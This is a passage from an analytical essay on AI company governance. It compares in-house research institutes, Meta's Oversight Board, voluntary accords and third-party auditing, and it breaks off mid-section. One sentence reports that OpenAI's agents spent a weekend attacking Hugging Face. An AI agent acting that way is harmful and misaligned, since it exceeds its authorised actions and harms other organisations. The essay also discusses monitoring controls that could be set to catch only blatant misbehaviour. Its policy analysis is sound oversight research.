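The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) included a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of the employees had known about a simulator test and had not told the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic.

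The survey measured whether people felt pressure, and someone who feels pressure can still refuse to approve an unsafe part. But the problem has been hard to remove. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that although Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

Safety staff at AI companies are in some ways in a weaker position than Boeing's inspectors were. Boeing's inspectors acted for a public agency that could ground the aircraft, and they could take a problem to officials outside the company. Safety staff at AI companies mostly answer only to the company. They also have less to cite in an argument. An aviation engineer can often show that a part fails a detailed standard developed from decades of accidents, while an AI researcher with an ambiguous test result may have only their own judgement.

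AI researchers do have more bargaining power, because rivals want to hire them. This should make them harder to intimidate, though it helps less if they hold valuable shares or if a dismissal for mishandling secrets makes other companies wary of hiring them. AI companies could find out how much pressure their safety staff feel by asking them Boeing's two questions every year. An outside firm could run the survey and send the answers directly to the board.

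## In-house research institutes and the freedom to publish

Anyone who reports a danger through management relies on each person further up to pass it on. Researchers at an in-house institute can avoid this by publishing their findings, so that directors, officials and customers can read them at the same time. This works only if the company lets them publish results it would rather keep quiet.

### How publishing could restrain a company

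An institute has no vote on a release, but its researchers see internal data that outsiders don't. If they publish evidence that a new model gives dangerous help to hackers, executives can still release the model, but they can't claim later that nobody knew, and lawyers for any victims will have the evidence in writing.

In the earlier invented example, a $2bn penalty for overruling the oversight body had an expected cost of only $0.5bn, because outsiders had a one-in-four chance of finding out. If an institute's publications raised that chance to three in four, the expected cost would rise to $1.5bn. The company could save at most $1bn by going ahead, so it would have a good reason to stop. But if a rival stood to take $2bn of business during the delay, the penalty would be enough to stop the company only when the chance of an accident was above 30%.

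A company can prevent or delay the publication of embarrassing research in several ways. It can steer researchers away from awkward questions, which is hard to notice from outside because the studies never begin. It can also hold a finished paper until after the launch, give the institute's computing power to another team, or dismiss the author. An independent institute would have to choose its own topics, publish without management's permission, and have funding and jobs that managers can't take away. Meta funds its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance for much the same reason.

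Some review before publication is still reasonable. A paper on hacking could contain a working attack, and a study of conversations could expose the people who had them. The company could list the grounds on which it may cut something and set a deadline for any cuts.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 with about 30 people, most of them from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the most dangerous things a model can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and Economic Research follows AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic also hired the economist Anton Korinek. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law.

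Jack Clark, who leads the institute, had run Anthropic's public policy work for more than five years. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that Clark expected the institute's staff to double every year.

In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the institute. It covers AI's spread through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, the effects of AI in everyday use, and AI's growing role in building AI. Anthropic promised to publish the findings and said the institute would also "shape the decisions Anthropic makes". That might mean releasing data the company would otherwise keep private, or changing how it launches a model.

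Anthropic drew up the agenda with its own staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and expects the institute's work to become an important source of information for the trust. This could matter more than the publications, because the trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, and a finding that alarmed them could eventually affect who runs the company. But Anthropic does not promise that the trustees will see every finding.

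### Who can block a paper

Anthropic's launch announcement and research agenda leave open who may delay, change or block a paper, and neither gives the researchers a right to publish over management's objection. In a job advertisement, Anthropic calls the institute "a new function within Anthropic", so it appears to be a department rather than a separate legal entity. The advertisement is for a communications lead who would "keep messaging aligned" with the rest of the company while preserving the institute's "distinct voice and mission". That would be an odd duty at an editorially separate institute, though it doesn't amount to a veto.

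Field asked Clark what would happen if the researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad. He replied that the founders had similar values about disclosure, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important despite the bad publicity it could bring. His answer may well be sincere, but it describes two people's intentions, and a junior researcher couldn't rely on it in a dispute.

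Anthropic also allocates the institute's resources informally. The company reserves computing for the main stage of training its best models and allocates the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark told Field that the institute had no fixed share, but that he expected no conflicts. He also said he had "no concerns" about funding, although Anthropic had just sued the US government over a Pentagon blacklisting. The company said the blacklisting put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk.

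Clark's seniority gives the institute some protection. Dismissing a co-founder over a paper would embarrass Anthropic, and he can take a complaint straight to Amodei. But Clark, like the other founders, owns a very large stake in the company, so the person best placed to defend an awkward finding could lose a lot of money because of it.

Anthropic has given clearer rights to outsiders. In a pilot in spring 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Under the contract, Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, details that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers could publish their results "even if they are inconvenient for Anthropic".

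Anthropic could interpret the exceptions for confidentiality and accuracy broadly. The outsiders also depended on Anthropic's tool, in which Claude sorts the conversations into categories and nobody reads the originals. Anthropic changed or removed some categories because they described ways to get around its safeguards, though it says this affected less than 5% of each study and that it told the researchers what it had changed and why. Even so, the contract puts in writing what Clark has only given assurances about, and Anthropic could give its own researchers the same terms now.

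### What the institute has published

| Published in 2026 | What it contains | How it could affect Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| Study of nearly 81,000 Claude users (March) | Their uses of AI, and their hopes and fears about it | Little risk; useful for improving the product |
| *When AI builds itself* (June) | Internal data on how far Claude speeds up Anthropic's work, and a case for being able to pause | Could encourage regulation, but also advertises Claude |
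| Outside studies of Claude conversations | Early findings by three research groups, with the data behind them | Some risk, since it reveals misuse |
| Measures of the pace of AI development (September) | Claude's share of AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its computing | Gives critics figures they would not otherwise have |

The most substantial of these is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro. They disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

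They also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. They reported in a footnote that, on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A company that only wanted to advertise its product might have left that result out.

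The report's position on pausing is a weaker test of independence. Clark and Favaro wrote that more time to deal with AI would probably be good, and that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less. This position requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agree, and it closely matches the reasoning Anthropic gave in February for dropping its unconditional safety pledge. Independent researchers might well have reached the same conclusion, but their agreement with management can't show whether they were free to disagree.

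Alarming research can also help sales. If Claude is powerful enough to speed up AI research, customers may want it for their own work. Clark told Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". The commercial benefit gives Anthropic a reason to keep paying for the institute, but mainly for research that makes the company look trustworthy or its models look impressive.

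Bad news about AI in general is also easier to publish than bad news about Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% of Americans in its own survey feared AI would cause job losses, which is uncomfortable for the whole industry but gives customers little reason to switch to a rival. A finding that Claude made lonely users more dependent on it would be a much harder test of the institute's freedom to publish. The institute plans to study emotional dependence, so it may face this test soon.

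In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic argued that the public needs figures like its September ones while the world considers slowing AI down. According to thezvi, one of those figures, that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, was among Nathan Calvin's reasons for doubting the company. Publication therefore served part of its purpose, since a critic could use a number Anthropic might have kept secret and the chief executive felt he should respond. There is no sign that it changed what Anthropic was doing.

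The best candidate for a decision changed by the institute's work is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic says analyses of cyber threats informed the project, and cites this as an example of how the institute's work can affect a release. Withholding Mythos from general sale was expensive, so research that contributed to it would be strong evidence of the institute's influence. But the Frontier Red Team existed before the institute did, and Anthropic has not said what the executives would have done without its work. Anthropic also says in *Societal Impacts* that it turns the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, which is plausible but equally hard to check.

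### What outsiders have made of it

Few outsiders have judged the institute itself. In *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, Ekpotu (2026) wrote that critics of the industry had long wanted this degree of openness, and he thought the institute's success would depend on whether Anthropic let the findings change what the company does. The Verge's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the Societal Impacts team from before the merger, found no direct equivalent at Anthropic's big competitors. One team member, Deep Ganguli, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

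Most of the criticism that bears on the institute is about Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People who share his view will presumably read the institute's warnings as lobbying. Anthropic made this easier by putting its former policy chief in charge of the institute and announcing on the same day that it would expand its lobbying team. The institute therefore has a particular need for rules that outsiders can inspect, even though none of this makes its research wrong.

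### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms. In 2020 they worked with outside academics on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that ever bigger models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training text, and wrote so fluently that readers might think the models understood what they wrote. Google was investing in the technology and already used a language model in its search engine.

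That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's diversity efforts. In early December Google told her it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

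Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline and that reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a protest letter, and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, apologised to staff for the distress the affair caused.

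In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. The press reported that she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. That month Google promised to improve how it reviews papers and handles sensitive departures.

Dean's complaint about missing research may have been fair, but journals and conferences routinely handle that by asking authors to revise. Telling the researchers to withdraw the paper or remove the company's name from it is much harder to explain as quality control.

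"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the dispute brought it many more readers. Trying to stop the paper therefore damaged Google's reputation. But the paper drew mostly on published research, and some of its authors worked at a university. Google could have stopped a study of its internal data much more easily, and such studies are what make an in-house institute worth having. The paper's fame also did little to help the team, which lost both its leaders within three months.

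### OpenAI's economists

The dispute at OpenAI was over economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises an investigation by WIRED. At least one other member of the team left. Unnamed sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do, such as lost jobs, and preferred findings like one that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

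Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

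The evidence is thinner than in Google's case because it consists of leaked messages and anonymous accounts, and eWeek names no paper that OpenAI blocked. Kwon's message is also ambiguous. He may have meant that a company that reports a problem should help solve it, which is sensible, but in practice researchers might have to wait for a solution before they could report the problem.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's economists belonged to Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team until he left the company. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He accepted that some limits are reasonable in industry, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules. But he concluded that "the constraints have become too much", according to Business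 Insider, which also reported his view that working at OpenAI had biased his research.

The bias Cunningham described would be hard to remove with any publication rule, because researchers who like their colleagues and own shares in the company may choose gentler questions without being told to. He now works at METR, where he has more distance from the companies he studies but depends on them for data.

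### Why research is not regulation

An in-house institute can credibly measure things that outsiders can't see and tell the public about them early. For example, no university could have collected Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude carries out. Legislators can use such figures even if they distrust the company's motives, as long as someone else can check them. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators inside the company to monitor these measures.

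Regulators do more than investigate, however. If Anthropic's researchers found that Claude was making vulnerable users more dependent on it, they could publish the result and recommend a change. The executives could then make the change, ask for another study or do nothing. A public agency could demand the underlying records, set a deadline for the fix and fine the company for missing it. The institute would have none of these powers even with complete editorial freedom, and a company could sincerely welcome criticism while ignoring every recommendation.

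Candour can also put a company at a disadvantage. If Anthropic publishes worrying figures and its rivals publish nothing, careless readers may conclude that Anthropic is the dangerous one, and its managers will wonder why they are funding evidence for their critics. An institute can't make other companies publish the same figures, but a law could, as it did for factories' emissions.

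## Meta's Oversight Board as a more independent design

Within narrow limits, Meta's Oversight Board can both publish findings and make executives act on them, whereas Anthropic's researchers can only publish theirs. The board hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not about AI models. Meta created and funds the board, but set it up as a legally separate body that issues binding rulings and publishes its reasons. None of the bodies described so far has all three features.

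### How Meta separated the Board from itself

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust in Delaware to pay for the Board. It is a purpose trust, like Anthropic's, and owns a small company that hires the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members. *Independence With a Purpose* (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019) explains that Facebook could easily have run the Board as part of its own business, but that the Board probably wouldn't have been independent enough.

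Members serve three-year terms and can stay for at most nine years. The trustees can drop a member whose work is unsatisfactory, but Meta's managers can't dismiss one for a ruling they dislike.

Meta has more influence over the trustees. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta appoints them, chooses their chair, and can tell any of them to resign around the end of a term without giving a reason. Trustees earn at least $200,000 a year under the deed, which gives them a financial reason to stay. But Meta can't narrow the Board's powers alone, because a change to the Board's charter needs the consent of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the Board's members.

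Lawyers and journalists usually describe the Board's rulings on posts as binding. Meta's commitment in the deed is slightly weaker, since it is only that Meta and its platforms "intend to follow" the rulings. Meta's contract with the trust's company may bind it more strictly.

### A doctored video of Joe Biden

In October 2022 Joe Biden, then US president, put an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kissed her cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of the moment, edited to make him seem to be touching her indecently. Another user reported the clip, but Meta left it up and rejected that user's appeal. The user then appealed to the Board, which chose the case from the hundreds of thousands of appeals it receives each year.

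On 5 February 2024 the Board ruled that the clip could stay. Meta's rule on manipulated media banned only videos altered with AI to make people appear to say things they hadn't said, and this clip was an ordinary edit of footage showing something Biden had done. But the Board called the rule incoherent. It advised Meta to extend the rule to audio and to fakes showing people doing things they hadn't done, and to label most fakes instead of removing them.

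Meta has 60 days to answer such advice, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. On the sixtieth day, it announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated material and stop removing videos solely because they had been altered. The advice changed how Meta treated fakes across its platforms, although Meta was free to reject it. The binding part of the decision had no effect because the clip was already up.

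The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a British local politician because the clip contained hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*).

Meta has sometimes obeyed a Board ruling but rejected the advice that came with it. In 2023 it followed the Board's order to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. But it rejected the Board's advice to suspend his accounts for six months, a step that could have caused Meta much more trouble in Cambodia than removing the video.

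### How much Meta has changed

Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's 300-plus recommendations in whole or in part. Independent counts are hard to find. MediaPost and Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* both say that Meta implemented that share, leaving out "in part."

Partial adoption could mean that Meta made a major reform except for one detail, or that it took a small piece of a plan it mostly rejected. The percentage also gives a request for clearer wording the same weight as a request to change how Meta's algorithms work. The count would be more useful if outsiders judged how important each recommendation was and whether Meta would have made the change anyway.

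After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election protections work. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published only activity figures, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026). Those figures don't measure how many harmful posts Meta missed or how many legitimate accounts it removed by mistake.

### Donald Trump's suspension

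Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, because Facebook's rules included no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that was in its rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and Trump regained access to his accounts in early 2023.

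This is probably the Board's best moment. It told a very powerful company that it couldn't invent a punishment for one user, and the company complied. It also refused to make an awkward political decision for Facebook.

Facebook had chosen to bring the case, however, and it controlled much of the evidence. It declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including ones about how its design had affected the spread of Trump's posts. The Board could publish the refusal but couldn't force an answer. The ruling also let Facebook pick the length of the ban, so the company could comply without giving up much.

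### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on hate speech, and decided to wait for users' reports before removing many kinds of rule-breaking post. These changes mattered far more than any single appeal. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that Meta had not consulted the Board, whose co-chair said the changes came as a surprise.

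The Board had few ways to respond. It can write a general opinion on a policy only if Meta asks for one, and ending fact-checking didn't produce the sort of appeal it normally hears. But it already had four open cases about hate speech. Paolo Carozza, a member who has since become co-chair, said in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* that the Board delayed those cases to question Meta about the new rules. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without showing that it had studied their effects on human rights. The Board could order Meta to take down particular posts but not to restore the old rules.

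In November 2025 Meta asked the Board for advice on one part of the plan, namely where to introduce Community Notes outside the United States. These notes rely on users to add context to misleading posts. Four months later the Board recommended excluding repressive countries, war zones and places about to hold major elections, or using great caution there, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. The Board also doubted that the notes could do the main job Meta intended for them, partly because they appear late and few users see them. By then Meta had replaced fact-checking in the United States.

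The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 campaign groups and other organisations, urged the whole Board to resign in February 2025. It argued that the members were lending respectability to a company that had abandoned oversight. A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta, but the company could have recovered from a week of bad press, and users would have lost a place to appeal. The members' decision to stay seems defensible, though it also showed Meta that it could make its biggest policy change in years without losing them.

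### Who pays, and for how long

Meta can't take back money it has given to the trust, even by closing the Board early. If the trustees decide the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression.

Once that money runs out, the board depends on Meta for more, because the trust's deed leaves any further payment to the company's "sole and absolute discretion". Meta gave $130m at the start and promised another $150m in 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the second sum as a three-year commitment, which averages $50m a year. In 2024, according to MediaPost, Meta promised at least $30m a year for the next three years.

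In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year, and staff expected more layoffs. It was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. A month later, Meta agreed to provide more money. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza wrote that the money would keep the Board running through 2028 but did not give the amount, which Reuters put at $13m.

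Members now know that a few harsh rulings could influence whether the Board survives beyond 2028, but there is no sign that this has silenced them. Five months after the new funding arrived, the co-chairs publicly accused Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" in elections, and in December the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case. The pressure could still have subtler effects, such as influencing which appeals the Board picks.

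An endowment would mostly solve this. At a 4% return, about $750m would pay for a $30m budget indefinitely, which Meta could easily afford. The trust can't build up such a fund on its own, because the deed keeps its money in a low-risk government fund unless Meta agrees to invest it elsewhere.

### What Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to copy

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create outside bodies that rule on specific questions and publish their reasons. Both are members of Meta's Board, so they may have an institutional interest in the idea, though they concede that the Board is "far from perfect". Platformer reported that one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body serving other technology companies. Carozza has said that the Board will share its lessons with AI developers.

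Their proposals are still worth considering, and Meta's Board doesn't fully meet all of them.

| Proposal | How far Meta's Board meets it |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | Meta can't reclaim past payments, but decides whether to make new ones |
| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Members have three-year terms and some protection; Meta can replace trustees without cause |
| Published reasons | The Board publishes its decisions |
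| A defined remit and a duty to act | Meta must carry out rulings on posts; the Board can't issue a policy opinion unless Meta asks |
| A public response to advice | Meta must reply within 60 days, but may refuse |

They also want members from many countries, and a body that controls its own membership. Both seem sensible, although a body that picks its own members can become narrow. Litman complains in *The problem with Meta's Oversight Board* that the Board puts important public questions in the hands of a few people, largely from similar ideological backgrounds. He works for CAMERA, a group that monitors media coverage of the Middle East and sent the Board a submission on how Meta should treat the Arabic word "shaheed", or martyr. More than 100 people and groups made written submissions, but Litman says the Board also held discussions with selected participants and revealed them only after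 it had decided. If so, the Board's published reasons gave readers an incomplete picture of how it reached its view.

Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. Meta's Board uses international human rights law alongside Meta's own rules. In free speech cases, it asks whether a restriction is clear enough to follow, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Human rights treaties bind governments, not companies, but Meta has said it will respect them. Human rights law gave the Board grounds to criticise Meta's January 2025 rules, whereas a reviewer that could only apply Meta's rules would have had to accept them.

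Human rights law would be less useful for deciding whether to release an AI model. It protects life and privacy, but it doesn't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much or how to test for it, so an AI oversight body would also need technical standards.

### What would not carry over

Anyone can look at a disputed post and judge whether the Board's reasoning makes sense. An oversight body at an AI company would have to leave much of the evidence about a dangerous model out of its published reasons, because that evidence might include a working cyberattack or details of the model's design. It could publish its conclusion, the kinds of test it relied on and any dissent. Readers would have to take more on trust, and the members would need their own technical staff to check what the company told them.

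The Board is also slow. Even its first fast-track rulings, on two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, took 12 days. In October 2026 Meta wrongly disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on a day of planned marches. Meta had apologised by the Monday, before the Board issued its statement on the Tuesday. Brazil's electoral court moved faster in a dispute over President Lula's campaign that same week, giving Meta 24 hours to prove it was treating both candidates equally, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reported that the court also doubled a daily fine on the company.

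A part-time board couldn't have ruled in time to stop OpenAI's agents during the weekend they spent attacking Hugging Face.

Meta's Board almost always acts after the company has made its decision. This works fairly well for posts because Meta can restore them, though a post about an election loses most of its value if it is restored after the vote. An appeal can't reverse a theft of model weights or a disease outbreak. An oversight body at an AI company would therefore need the power to approve the riskiest steps before the company took them, which Meta has never given its Board.

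Such a power would also make the body's decisions far more expensive for the company. Meta has obeyed the Board in some 200 cases, but restoring a post costs it almost nothing, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept a ruling that cost it $1bn. Meta sometimes refused the Board's advice when following it threatened something the company valued more, as with Hun Sen's accounts.

The design would work much better for complaints about AI products already in use. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave, but Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's Board, has objected that nobody can enforce it. A separately funded panel could hear from users who thought Claude had violated the constitution, order Anthropic to correct specific faults and publish its reasons. Most of those cases could wait a few weeks, and the evidence would often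 be a conversation the user was willing to share.

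## Outside auditors, governments and courts behind the inside body

Meta obeys its Oversight Board's rulings partly because restoring a post costs it almost nothing. A body that might hold back a $1bn model release needs more than the company's promise to obey. A government could back the body's decisions by punishing companies that ignore their own overseers.

### Enforced self-regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described a system they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own detailed rules, and a public agency approves them or demands stricter ones. Breaking the approved rules is against the law. A compliance group inside the company does most of the inspecting, while the agency mainly checks that the group is independent and thorough. If managers overrule the group, its director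 must tell the agency.

This duty to report could make overruling an oversight body much more expensive. In the earlier invented example, secrecy cut the deterrent effect of a $2bn penalty to $0.5bn. If the chief overseer had to report the decision, the company could expect to pay close to the full $2bn. Even that might not deter it if a rival was waiting to take its customers.

Companies have a reason to write vague rules, and the compliance group still works for the company. The agency needs staff who know enough to recognise weak rules or a frightened inspector. But they don't need to know as much about each model as the people who trained it, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

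Ayres and Braithwaite also thought regulators should escalate gradually, from persuasion and warnings to fines, and only then to suspending or revoking a licence. In 2026 the US federal government tried persuasion on AI companies and took two models off the market, but it had few ordinary penalties between those two steps.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord creates no legal requirement, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies, according to the National Law Review, although Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

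The companies promised four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates for the four layers on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | Date agreed in December | What the companies left open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the controls must be |
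| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December | Whether the team can stop a release |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December | Who qualifies, what "independent" means, what standard applies and whether anyone publishes the results |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | Who counts as independent, and what the committee must do about a bad report |

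The companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls it will test. Some may ask the auditor to help write those standards, so it would be testing controls against standards it helped write. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict and adds that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but she is right that the promise allows such differences. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

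The auditor's task is to check whether the controls "are operating as intended", but a company could set a low standard for what they are intended to do. If it set its monitors to catch only the most blatant misbehaviour, an honest auditor could report that they worked perfectly, and the model might still be dangerous.

The promise to have a board committee is just as loose. OpenAI could presumably meet it with its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, but another company could apparently do so with a committee that only reads reports twice a year.

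Voluntary promises to one president also may not outlast that president. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden administration (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The Accord's signatories, however, wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their four steps into law.

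### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that the Accord already has some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that announces safety controls and then doesn't maintain them. Cato likes this arrangement because companies can adapt their methods as the technology changes but still face consequences for breaking their promises.

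In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for breaking the settlement. The process can be slow because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order first and seeks a fine only if the company breaks that order. An AI company could release several generations of models in the seven years between Facebook's settlement and its fine.

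A vague promise is also hard to enforce. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company had misled its customers about something that mattered to them. A company that promised an independent auditor but hired a lenient one could argue that it had told the truth.

Cato also points out that there would be no promise to enforce against a new AI company that hadn't signed the Accord. It adds that nobody has said which agency or document determines whether controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. Cato worries that this uncertainty gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. That could harm safety as well as fairness, because a company that fears arbitrary punishment has a reason to promise as little as possible.

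Cato counts it as a strength that companies can choose their own auditors, who need no government license. The best experiment on this question suggests that letting companies choose is a serious weakness.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

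On paper, the safeguards were stronger than anything in the Accord. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $500 at the time), so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

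Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
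- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these factories. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the law.

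The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one, so the auditors were not the main problem.

Average pollution from the factories under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly through cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator warned or cited most offenders but often cut off the electricity or threatened closure when pollution was more than ten times the limit, so honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where a factory faced a severe penalty.

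The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The size of the fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Two years may be too short for factories and inspectors to learn how to collude. Still, the results persuaded the regulator to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, reports that the regulator also set the auditors' fees in advance.

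### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

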